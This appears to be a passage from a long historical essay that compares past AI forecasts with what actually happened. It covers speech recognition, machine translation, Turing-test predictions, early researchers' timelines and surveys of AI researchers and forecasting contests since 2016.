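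If the program counted only trigrams, both sentences would have a probability of zero, however clearly the person spoke. IBM's solution was smoothing, which takes a weighted average of the frequencies for three words, two words and one. Here the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

| | nine | mine |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency after "starts at" | 0 | 0 |
| Frequency after "at" | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Frequency anywhere | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
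| Weighted average | 0.00602 | 0.00007 |
| Probability of the sound, given the word | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Product of the last two rows | 0.00012 | 0.0000021 |

The program chooses "nine", by about 57 to 1, with no information about what a meeting is. Paul Garvin's 1954 translation codes also chose words by their neighbours, but Garvin had to write each code by hand, and each gave only a yes or no. A computer could count millions of trigrams and weigh the counts against the sound.

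Even the IBM group thought trigrams were crude, and its members were "sure" that a model based on grammar would do better. But adding parts of speech did not help.

### IBM's promise for 1984

Around 1978 the group decided to build a program with a 5,000-word vocabulary that would recognise sentences read aloud from IBM's internal correspondence. The group promised management that the program would run in roughly real time by 1984, and according to Jelinek it kept the promise. The researchers named the program Tangora after Albert Tangora, who had typed 147 words a minute for an hour at a business show in 1923.

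This estimate was for a project with a carefully limited goal. Speakers had to pause between words, and the researchers trained the program separately for each speaker. Harpy had handled connected speech eight years earlier, but only in sentences from an artificial grammar. Jelinek gives no error rate, so his account supports the claim about speed but no claim about accuracy.

Dictation programs required pauses between words until 1997, when Dragon Systems, the Bakers' company, released NaturallySpeaking. Reddy, Xuedong Huang and James Baker write in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that the program took 15 years to develop. The company concentrated on simpler methods that worked well on an ordinary desktop computer. RAND's 1974 forecast that typewriters might take dictation in the 1980s and 1990s was therefore about right.

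Reddy's own forecast was less accurate. In 1976 he predicted that a system for connected speech could cost $20,000 within ten years. It took longer, as he and his co-authors acknowledge, although the eventual price was much lower.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

The plan that Moto-oka, in *Fifth Generation Computer Systems*, presented to a Tokyo conference in October 1981 was much broader. Japan's trade ministry would spend ten years, from 1982, developing computers that could reason and communicate more like people. Gaines, in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, lists the targets, which included:

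- Translation between several languages, with a vocabulary of 100,000 words and 90 per cent accuracy. People would translate the rest, and the total cost would be at most 30 per cent of the cost of human translation.
- A typewriter that took dictation, starting with a few hundred words and growing to 10,000, and used the meaning of the text to correct its errors.
- A program that answered questions, with 2,000 Japanese words and 1,000 rules of inference after five years, then 5,000 words and 10,000 rules.

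The translation target has precise numbers but no clear test, because it could mean that 90 per cent of the words are right or that 90 per cent of the sentences are, which is far harder. The cost limit was less ambitious than it looks, because in ALPAC's 1966 figures raw machine output already cost about 35 per cent as much as a cheap human translation. The difficulty was making the output good enough that people didn't have to redo it.

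Gaines, who was not part of the project, thought the translation target "not too demanding" for technical material and the speech target "not very demanding". His evidence on speech included IBM programs that had recognised between 67 and 99 per cent of one speaker's words, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, far short of 10,000. Earlier in the paper, he had warned that forecasts about computers had proved "notoriously wrong".

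By the halfway point, translation was no longer a direct part of the FGCS project. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the project's research institute, reported this at a translation conference in September 1987. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987) described the project as a source of components for future translation systems. An electronic dictionary had become a separate national project.

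Fuchi mainly measured how long programs took to work out the grammar of three English sentences. On one of them, a new program took 1.75 seconds and an older one took 112.5. That sentence had five possible structures, but the test covered only grammar, so the programs did not have to decide which structure the writer had meant, as a translator would.

When the project ended, JIPDEC (1993), the Japanese computing centre that publicised its results, described them as "parallel knowledge processing technology". No translation system of the promised kind existed by 1992. This is weaker evidence of how hard translation is than a failed ten-year attempt would have been, because the institute had put its effort into computers and programming languages.

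### DARPA's deadlines

The United States responded with a programme of its own. ARPA, by then called DARPA, planned to spend $50 million in the first year and $150 million in the third. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) sets these targets, by US fiscal years, which end in September:

| Year | Speech | Language |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 100 words, one known speaker, severe noise | commands and questions to a database |
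| 1988 | sentences from 1,000 words, adapting to the speaker, little noise | paragraph-length intelligence reports on air threats |
| 1989 | 200 words, any speaker, severe noise and high stress | none |
| 1990 | none | a planning assistant that converses about a task |
| 1992 | sentences from 10,000 words, any speaker, natural grammar, moderate noise | none |
| 1993 | none | planning support for several users, and understanding of streams of text |

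DARPA wanted speech recognition that worked in noise for fighter pilots and with large vocabularies for naval commanders. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* notes that DARPA set many of its benchmarks with these uses in mind. DARPA hoped that demanding uses would "pull" the technology forward, but a commander's need for a 10,000-word vocabulary did not show that researchers could provide one by 1992.

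The speech targets also had no maximum error rate, unlike the 1971 plan, so they are harder to judge. The 1988 target is the clearest success. Sphinx, a Carnegie-Mellon program from 1987, recognised continuous speech with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. It didn't need to adapt to each speaker, because its builders had trained it on recordings of many people. Most earlier recognisers worked with only one person's voice. Time's *Developing machines that will both speak and listen* reported that such a machine might stop working if its owner caught a cold.

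Speech recognition was harder in the cockpit. In a 1989 review of the field, *White Paper on Spoken Language Systems*, five leading speech researchers, including Makhoul and Jelinek, wrote that performance typically fell in noisy military vehicles and aircraft. They still described speech recognition for pilots as something that "could be useful", and thought it would need to get more than 98 per cent of words right.

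The 1992 target was also missed. In early 1992, researchers were only beginning to test programs on people reading newspaper articles aloud, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. The National Academies' *Voice Communication Between Humans and Machines* (1994) includes a report of progress on 10,000-word recognition from the Japanese company NEC, but NEC's recognition of continuous speech from any speaker covered only 1,000 words. By 1995, a program that could handle both a very large vocabulary and unfamiliar speakers was competing in American tests, but the speakers were still reading aloud.

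The language targets went worse. Sparck Jones (1994) writes in *Natural Language Processing*, a history of the field, that by the early 1980s reliable language programs had clearly proved much harder to build than people had supposed, even for "heavily restricted applications". DARPA later funded programs that answered freely worded questions about airline flights. These programs could count as conversational assistants in a narrow sense, but they could not have helped an admiral plan a battle.

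### Strangers, newspapers and telephones

Speech recognition improved quickly in tests on spoken questions about naval ships, which used a 1,000-word vocabulary and unfamiliar speakers. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, reports that the word error rate fell from roughly 20 per cent to 3.6 per cent over about four years to 1991. All these programs used a list of allowed word pairs to limit their choices.

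In 1989 Makhoul and colleagues forecast that, within a decade, large-vocabulary recognition of continuous speech could be good enough for "some everyday applications". They thought this would require cutting errors to about a fifth. Their forecast came true on time. In 1996 the brokerage Charles Schwab began using speech recognition to give share prices over the telephone. SRI's *Natural language speech recognition* describes this as the first use of its software by a major corporation. Dragon's dictation program followed in 1997.

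These successes still left machines far behind people. Lippmann compared the best published results for each task:

| Task | Machine errors | Human errors |
|---|---|---|
| Strings of digits | 0.72% | 0.009% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 5% | 1.6% |
| Questions about ships, with the word list | 3.6% | 0.1% |
| Business news, close microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
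| Telephone conversation | 43% | 4% |

The figures for digits count whole strings, and the others count letters or words. The comparison favours the machines because no single program achieved all these scores, but it also favours people because they could often replay a recording. The figure of 0.1 per cent comes from one listener. But most of the gaps are more than tenfold, which is too large for these differences to explain.

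Conversation was hard partly because people speak differently when they are not reading. In one experiment, people talked freely and later read transcripts of their conversations aloud. A speech recognition program got 52.6 per cent of the words wrong in the original conversations and 28.8 per cent in the readings. Because the words were the same, almost half the errors in the original conversations came from the way people had spoken.

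After about 2010, researchers reduced these errors further with deep neural networks, which are programs with many layers of simple units whose connections change during training. Reddy and his co-authors explain that these networks could replace the older calculation of how well a sound matched each state, while the rest of the recogniser stayed much the same.

In October 2016 Microsoft announced that its program had reached human parity on a standard test of telephone conversations between strangers. It got 5.9 per cent of words wrong, the same as professional transcribers. IBM disputed this in March 2017. Its own program had an error rate of 5.5 per cent, but IBM found that careful transcribers could achieve 5.1 per cent. Microsoft matched that figure in August.

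The two companies disagreed even more about calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's transcribers got 11.3 per cent of the words wrong and its program 11.1 per cent. IBM's transcribers got only 6.8 per cent wrong and its program 10.3 per cent. So by 2017 machines had matched good transcribers on one kind of call, but whether they had on the other depended on whose transcribers they were compared with.

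### From translation to conversation

In 1987 Jelinek's group applied its speech formula to translation. To translate a French sentence F, the program looked for the English sentence E that maximised P(F|E)P(E). It treated the French as a garbled version of an English original. The group estimated the probabilities from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

When the researchers submitted their first results to a conference in 1988, an anonymous reviewer wrote, "The crude force of computers is not science." The reviewer noted that the mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested a statistical approach in 1949, but thought everyone had recognised it as a mistake by 1950. In 2006, Google built a free public translation service on this approach.

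Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" shows one weakness of the early versions. To translate it into French, a program might have to choose between *dans le parc* (in the playpen) and *dans le stylo* (in the writing pen). A trigram model uses only the two preceding words, *dans le*, which would be the same in a translation of "The ink was in the pen." The program would make the same choice for both sentences unless it had stored a longer phrase.

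Neural translation programs use the whole sentence, so "box" can affect the translation of "pen". Google began switching to them in November 2016, after human judges comparing isolated, simple sentences found 60 per cent fewer errors on average in the neural translations than in its older ones. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its program had matched human quality in translating Chinese news into English, but other researchers found that judges who could read whole articles preferred the human translations.

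Large language models extended P(W). Like trigram models, they predict what comes next, but they can use thousands of preceding words instead of two. They learn from so much text that the same program can translate, answer questions and hold a conversation. OpenAI released one such program, ChatGPT, to the public in November 2022.

Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, ran five-minute tests in which each questioner talked to a person and a program at the same time. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of person, questioners took it for the human 73 per cent of the time, so Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late.

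### What machines still get wrong

Speech recognition is now excellent in good conditions. Canary-Qwen, which led a public ranking of English recognisers when Nvidia released it in July 2025, gets about 1.6 per cent of words wrong on clearly read audiobooks and about 10 per cent wrong on recordings of meetings. In 1989, Makhoul and colleagues set a long-term goal, with no target date, of an error rate of 1 per cent or less on natural speech. Canary-Qwen is still well short of that goal on meetings.

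Noise also remains a problem. Canary-Qwen's error rate on audiobooks rises to about 10 per cent when the added noise is as loud as the voice. Lippmann cites older experiments in which people got less than 2 per cent of words wrong at similar noise levels, although the type of noise and the sentences were different.

Accents and dialects can matter as much. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from five large companies on interviews with Americans. On average, the recognisers got 35 per cent of words wrong for Black speakers and 19 per cent for white speakers. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the acoustic models, which were probably trained on too few recordings of Black speakers.

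Less-used languages have even fewer recordings. In November 2025 Meta released recognisers for more than 1,600 languages. The best of them got fewer than 10 per cent of characters wrong in 78 per cent of those languages, but had higher error rates in the other several hundred. Nobody in 1971 was proposing to cover even ten languages, but speakers of the languages with higher error rates may reasonably feel that speech recognition does not yet work for them.

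The organisers of the main annual machine translation (MT) contest subtitled their 2024 report "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet" and their 2025 report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". The leading programs had become so good on ordinary texts that the organisers needed harder texts to tell the programs apart.

### What had been missing

Researchers had the statistical idea decades before it worked well, so not having it cannot explain the delay. They still lacked data, computing power, good learning methods and shared tests.

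**Data.** A speech sound changes with its neighbours, so recognisers of the late 1980s had a separate model for each combination of three sounds. Makhoul and colleagues estimated that a reliable model needed at least 50 examples. In half an hour of one person's speech they counted 2,524 different combinations, but only 75 occurred more than 50 times, and 518 occurred just once. Language models needed even more data. By the mid-1990s researchers had over 300 million words of text for estimating the probabilities of three-word sequences (trigrams), and web companies later had billions of search queries a month.

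**Computing power.** The same researchers calculated how much work a recogniser needed to do for each second of speech:

4,000 sound models × 3 states × 3 curves per state × 25 measurements × 10 operations × 100 time slices = 900 million operations

That is about 2,500 times what Carnegie-Mellon's PDP-10 could do in a second. The researchers thought that engineers could always build special hardware to run one finished method quickly. They had a greater need for fast, general-purpose computers to try out many methods, because an idea that takes weeks to test delays all the work that depends on it.

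Hidden Markov models gave computers an efficient way to learn from recordings. Neural networks later learned useful features of the sound, which people had previously chosen by hand. Theorists were not always pleased with this, and Sparck Jones thought it unfortunate that the most successful ARPA speech program was also "the least theoretically interesting".

In the 1970s each ARPA team chose its own task, but by the late 1980s laboratories were testing speech recognition on the same recordings and counting wrong words the same way. Language understanding had no shared test because researchers did not agree on what output would show that a program had understood a sentence. This is one reason reliable transcription came decades before reliable conversation.

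### Forecasts and arrivals

In the table below, the narrow reading is the easiest test that reasonably fits the forecaster's words. The broad reading is roughly what a newspaper reader might have imagined. The dates for the broad reading are judgements, and some could be off by several years.

Several forecasts were on time or even early if read narrowly, especially those that specified a vocabulary size and a task, but the same goals often took decades longer if read broadly. The 1971 speech plan was exactly on time if its goal was a system like Harpy, but about forty years late if its goal was a machine that could follow ordinary conversation.

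| Forecast | Due | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950: conversation that passes for human | about 2000 | 2025, for five minutes | disputed for long conversations with experts |
| Dostert, 1954: translation in important fields | 1957–59 | 1964, Russian to English with editors | about 2016 |
| Licklider, 1960: significant speech recognition | 1965 | 1976 | 1997 |
| ARPA study group, 1971: 1,000-word speech understanding | 1976 | 1976 | about 2017 |
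| Turn and colleagues, 1974: dictation typewriters | 1980s–90s | 1984, with pauses | 1997 |
| Reddy, 1976: connected speech for $20,000 | 1986 | by 1997 | 2011, on phones |
| IBM, about 1978: 5,000-word dictation | 1984 | 1984, with pauses | 1997 |
| Fifth Generation, 1981: 90% accurate translation | about 1992 | late 2000s, with editors | about 2016 |
| Fifth Generation, 1981: 10,000-word dictation | about 1992 | by 1989, in English with pauses | 1997 |
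| DARPA, 1983: 1,000-word sentences | 1988 | 1987 | 1991, with under 4% errors |
| DARPA, 1983: conversational planning assistant | 1990 | early 1990s, for flights | about 2023 |
| DARPA, 1983: 10,000 words, any speaker | 1992 | by 1995, reading aloud | about 2017 |
| Makhoul and colleagues, 1989: everyday applications | 1999 | 1996 | 2011, on phones |

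## Were early AI researchers as optimistic as their reputation?

Some of the most prominent early AI researchers were as optimistic as their reputation. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky both made forecasts that were decades too early. But in the earliest known poll of researchers, from 1972, the typical respondent expected machines to take about fifty years to reach human-level intelligence. That poll covers nearly six times as many people as all the other recorded forecasts from before 1980 combined.

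### What the founders committed themselves to

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) is more modest than people tend to remember. It conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Its only dated claim was that in a single summer ten people could make "a significant advance" on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language. It admitted that nobody had yet stated its idea about language precisely or worked out any examples.

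Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal's predictions very wrong, because all the tasks it listed proved much harder than the proposers had expected. That is a fair judgment of what the proposers hoped for, but it is harsh on their actual prediction, which one good result on one problem would have fulfilled. John McCarthy did hope for more, and in 2006 he said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations because AI was "harder than we thought", according to *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016), a review that traces many early predictions to their original sources.

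Simon went much further. On 14 November 1957 he gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh that he had written with Allen Newell, who later chaired ARPA's speech study group. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, made four predictions for the next ten years:

- A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out.
- A computer would find and prove an important new theorem.
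- Critics would accept that a computer's music had considerable aesthetic value.
- Most psychological theories would be computer programs, or statements about what such programs are like.

Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence Simon gave. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had a program that proved theorems, another program could learn to tell an O from an A, and a computer in Illinois composed music. Simon warned that such successes were "still very few". But he also said, without giving a date, that machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind in a "visible future".

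The chess prediction came true thirty years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. The predictions about theorems and music are harder to score because Simon did not say what would count as "important" or "considerable". *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) shows how easily people could disagree about this. A leading researcher had praised a geometry program's proof that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles as one that "the greatest mathematicians of 2000 years have failed to notice", but Pappus had given the same proof in about AD 300.

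In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years" of any work a man could do. Muehlhauser thinks later writers exaggerate this forecast, because Simon also expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as those involving rough ground or face-to-face service. But people would have a comparative advantage in the jobs where they were least far behind, even if machines were better at everything. The context therefore makes Simon's forecast about employment more moderate, but his forecast about what machines could do by 1980 was still wrong.

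Minsky made his firmest forecast in 1967. He was "convinced" that within a generation few areas of intellect would remain beyond machines and "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. "Few" and "substantially" allow for some exceptions, but not enough to make the forecast right. In the mid-1990s speech recognisers still struggled with telephone conversations, and no program could work out what a fable was about.

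### The quotation that Minsky denied

The boldest forecast, which is also the least reliable, appeared in *Life* magazine in November 1970, in an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot built at Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years, or between 1973 and 1978. Minsky reportedly said it would be able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics.

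Minsky denied saying this and wrote a long rebuttal, which Muehlhauser could not find. In an interview published in 1997, Minsky called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or completely out of context. Darrach described the robot hurrying from office to office, but Raphael said the team had never demonstrated anything for him. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

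Minsky's own account of his views has a weakness too. He recalled agreeing with McCarthy that an intelligent machine might take "four to four hundred years", but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of him saying so is from 1981.

Minsky and Papert's funding proposal of December 1970 is better evidence, because they wrote it within weeks of the article. They were asking ARPA for money, so they had good reason to sound confident, yet they expected many years of work and set no date. Minsky probably did not seriously expect human-level intelligence by 1978, though he may have said something careless to a reporter. He could be too optimistic about a particular task, as he was about the circuit-repairing machine in 1973.

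### Colleagues who expected less

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, also signed the Dartmouth proposal. In 1963 he wrote that the problem of machines becoming cleverer than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose. Three years before the ALPAC report, he thought that first-rate translation would require programs with at least a primitive notion of meaning, and he called this next step "rather formidable".

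John Pierce, who later chaired ALPAC, argued with McCarthy and Minsky at a panel discussion in 1961. McCarthy told Pierce that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Minsky said he would bet that an IBM 704, a 1950s computer, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

J. C. R. Licklider was optimistic about speech but much less certain about intelligence in general. In 1960 he cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much military thinking on their own before 1980. He added that people might remain essential partners for another 500 years.

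Most early publications on AI contain no forecast of when human-level machines would arrive. Muehlhauser suggests that sceptics may have had less reason to write about timelines. The mathematician I. J. Good was unusual because he published several dates and revised them. In 1962 he guessed 1978 as the date of a machine that would set off explosive growth in science. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

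### What Dreyfus got right and wrong

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, was the best-known critic of the time. In his 1965 report for RAND, he argued that AI repeated a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". Translation was his clearest example, and another was Herbert Gelernter's geometry program. Gelernter had written in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they had not done so by 1963.

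Dreyfus thought these difficulties had a common cause. The programs of the time followed explicit rules or worked through lists of possibilities. People, he argued, can do three things that such programs cannot:

- They notice something relevant at the edge of their attention without checking every alternative.
- They tell the essential features of a situation from the accidental ones.
- They cope with an ambiguous remark without first spelling out everything it could mean.

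He concluded that the harder kinds of intelligent behaviour would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", and that the only existing model for such computers was the human brain.

Dreyfus was right to doubt Simon's chess prediction and to expect ambiguity to be a serious obstacle. Eugene Charniak encountered that obstacle a few years later with his story about Jack's birthday present. Muehlhauser had expected little from a philosopher's critique of AI, but after reading Dreyfus's report he judged it largely correct "for roughly the right reasons".

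But Dreyfus was wrong about digital computers, which now translate well and beat every human chess player. Muehlhauser points out that he often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the 1960s. Read that way, his conclusion holds up much better. Even so, he did not allow for researchers finding new methods for the same kind of machine.

In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert objected that Dreyfus had judged all possible computers by the "puny machines" of the first decade and had never asked what one with a million times the capacity could do. This was a strong objection, since limited computing power was one of the main reasons speech recognition took so long. Papert also reported that a chess program had beaten Dreyfus while one of his papers was in press.

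Papert was less convincing about forecasts. He wrote that people could more easily accuse Simon of underestimating what AI would achieve than of exaggerating it. The memo is dated January 1968, two months after the ten-year period of Simon's forecast ended.

### The poll of 1972

Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in AI or close to it. One question asked how many years it would be before a computing system showed "intelligence at adult human level". Sotala, in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, gives the number who chose each answer:

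| Years from 1972 | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

These add up to 63, so four people apparently skipped the question. The median respondent is the 32nd, who chose 50 years, or 2022.

The answer options probably affected this result. Someone who expected human-level AI in 35 years had to choose between 20 and 50. If the estimates of those who chose 50 were actually spread evenly between 20 and 50 years, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Even allowing for rounding, the median was above 20 years, because 46 of the 63 respondents chose a later option.

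The respondents also had more experience to go on than Simon had in 1957, because ALPAC had reported and Simon's deadline had passed. Michie called language interpretation "the graveyard of many well-financed projects" for translation. They were also forecasting adult intelligence as a whole, a far harder goal than any single task. A researcher could, without contradiction, expect adult intelligence to take fifty years and a 1,000-word speech program to take five, and the speech program did arrive on time.

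A poll also includes people who would never have volunteered a forecast. Sotala suggests that experts who choose to publish predictions are more optimistic than the mainstream of their field, though he calls the poll only one piece of evidence for this.

The poll has other weaknesses. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that Michie said little about the method, and that it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. Nobody seems to have asked the respondents how confident they were. Michie thought there was no "objective basis" for such forecasts, and offered the answers only as samples of opinion. Still, the respondents' caution fits another study of the time. Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), who also consulted AI experts, began *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* by describing machines as "still remote" from human-level thought.

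The 17 people who chose 20 years or less were too optimistic. The 20 who chose 50 years were predicting 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT, and whether they were too early depends on a test that the poll did not specify. The largest group, who expected more than 50 years, were not too optimistic. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, found that the poll's median of 50 years was longer than the median in almost every later survey up to 2015, which was typically 30 to 40 years.

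### Ninety-five predictions and one spreadsheet column

Much of the statistical case against AI forecasters comes from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). Researchers at the Singularity Institute, a research organisation concerned with advanced AI, had searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards, 95 of which gave a date for roughly human-level AI.

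Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He used the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50 per cent probability, or the median answer to a survey. This made the predictions comparable but removed most of the uncertainty. For example, "four to 400 years" from 1981 would become 2183.

The predictions varied widely, often by fifty years or more, but 34 of the 95 (36 per cent) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the forecast. Armstrong and Sotala mention a cynical explanation, that such a date makes a forecaster's work seem relevant but is too distant to embarrass them during their career. The data cannot show whether that was anyone's motive. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI just in time to save them from death, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 forecasters chose a date within five years of the end of their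 expected lifespan.

Their most striking claim was that experts did no better than anyone else. In their figures, 21 of 62 experts and 13 of 33 non-experts chose dates 16 to 25 years ahead, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Strictly, they could claim only that the forecasts looked similar, because most of the dates had not yet arrived and nobody could say which group was more accurate.

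The comparison also rested on a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert, only one for how the forecaster had reached the prediction. One possible entry in that column was "expert authority", and 62 predictions had this label, the same as the supposed number of experts. An AI researcher who gave an argument or a model therefore counted as a non-expert, while Darrach, the *Life* journalist, counted as an expert. Good and several others appeared in both groups because they had made more than one prediction. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

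Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation, separating researchers who worked specifically on AGI from other AI researchers:

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Experts and non-experts made different forecasts, contrary to what has been claimed. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years away, and about four times as likely as people outside the three named groups. The data are sparse, so the exact percentages are unreliable.

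The error did not change the findings that forecasts disagreed widely and that they clustered overall at 16 to 25 years, since neither depends on who was an expert. Armstrong thought the tendency to predict AI in 10 to 25 years also still held in every group except the last. But nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside the cluster, so the old joke that AI is always twenty years away is an exaggeration.

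### Whose forecasts survive

Muehlhauser examined who made the 65 forecasts by individuals in an edited version of the same collection. Only five came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971. Another 18 came from a close-knit group of futurists who met in the 1990s, many through the same mailing lists, and 23 came from interviews Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those three groups account for about 70 per cent of the total.

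The collectors had links to some of these people. One of the 1990s futurists had co-founded the institute behind the collection, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website the institute had created. Muehlhauser thought collectors with different contacts, such as people in machine learning, might have found quite different forecasts.

The collection also has very few quotations from people who had become more cautious. It contains only three forecasts by individuals between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Muehlhauser's reading of several histories suggests that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as something that might arrive soon, partly because the early forecasts had failed.

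A small invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in 1970 a field has 100 researchers, each with a private opinion about when human-level AI will arrive. Journalists and later authors are much more likely to quote the exciting opinions:

| Expected wait | Researchers | Chance of a quotation | Quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 20 years | 30 | 10% | 3 |
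| 50 years | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| 100 years | 20 | 5% | 1 |

The median researcher expects AI in 50 years, but the median forecast in the 11 quotations is 20 years, even though each quotation accurately records what a researcher said. Only 40 per cent of the researchers expect AI within 20 years, compared with 73 per cent of those quoted.

By 1991 the bias was even stronger. Eight of the quoted predictions had failed, and the other three were still unresolved and therefore less interesting. An author collecting famous failed predictions would have found eight, all of them too optimistic, and might have concluded that the whole field was too optimistic.

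In the real collection, Armstrong's method similarly turned the 1972 poll into one entry, with the same weight as a single person's guess. Grace counted only 11 other predictions from before 1980, so the poll's 63 mostly cautious answers would have outnumbered them if each had counted as a separate entry.

Selection cannot fully explain the reputation, however. Simon and Minsky did make their forecasts of 1957, 1960 and 1967, and they led two of the field's most important laboratories. The poll came later, after several disappointments, so it cannot show what a typical researcher thought in 1960, and no poll from that time is known. Grace accepts that researchers may have been extremely optimistic in the very early days.

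## Have forecasts of the last ten years erred in the same direction?

Forecasts made since 2016 have erred in both directions. Researchers and professional forecasters mostly expected AI to master mathematics and written tests later than it did, in one case more than twenty years later. Car companies expected driverless cars much too early. The evidence is better than it is for forecasts from the 1950s and 1960s, because many recent forecasts come from surveys and contests that recorded everyone's answers in advance, not just the memorable ones.

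### Four surveys of AI researchers

In May and June 2016, 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences answered questions about the future of their field. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, asked them when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each person gave three probabilities, the researchers fitted a curve to them, and the average of all the curves gave the combined forecast. Later surveys asked much the same thing:

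| Survey | Researchers | 50% chance that machines do every task better | 50% chance that machines can do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2060 | not compared here |
| 2022 | about 700 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The main forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) notes that ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released in the year between the last two surveys. The 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), also surveyed again some people who had answered in 2016. Their combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, so they had become more cautious shortly before language programs improved dramatically.

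None of these dates has arrived, so the changes show only that researchers changed their minds. The wording of the question affected the answers more than the events of that year did. In 2023, half the respondents were asked for the year by which they saw a 50 per cent chance, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The other half were asked for probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answer was 34 years away.

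Forecasts for single tasks are easier to check. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to outperform people at translation by 2024, at writing high-school essays by 2026 and at driving a truck by 2027. The translation forecast was roughly right, at least for ordinary texts in widely used languages. AI learned to write essays sooner than expected, since ChatGPT could produce a competent one at the end of 2022. The truck-driving forecast can't be judged until next year.

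The largest error was in mathematics. The 2023 survey counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system for it within a year. Respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems good enough for a top journal, and 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Of the survey's 39 tasks, these were among the ones expected to take longest. But in September 2026, three years after the survey, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Millennium problem on the equations of fluid flow (Live Science, *Why would you ruin your career?*).

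### Paying people to forecast test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score that any program would have reached on four tests by 30 June of each of the next four years. One test, MATH, consists of competition problems that need a worked-out answer. Another, MMLU, has multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. These were the results for the first year:

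| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

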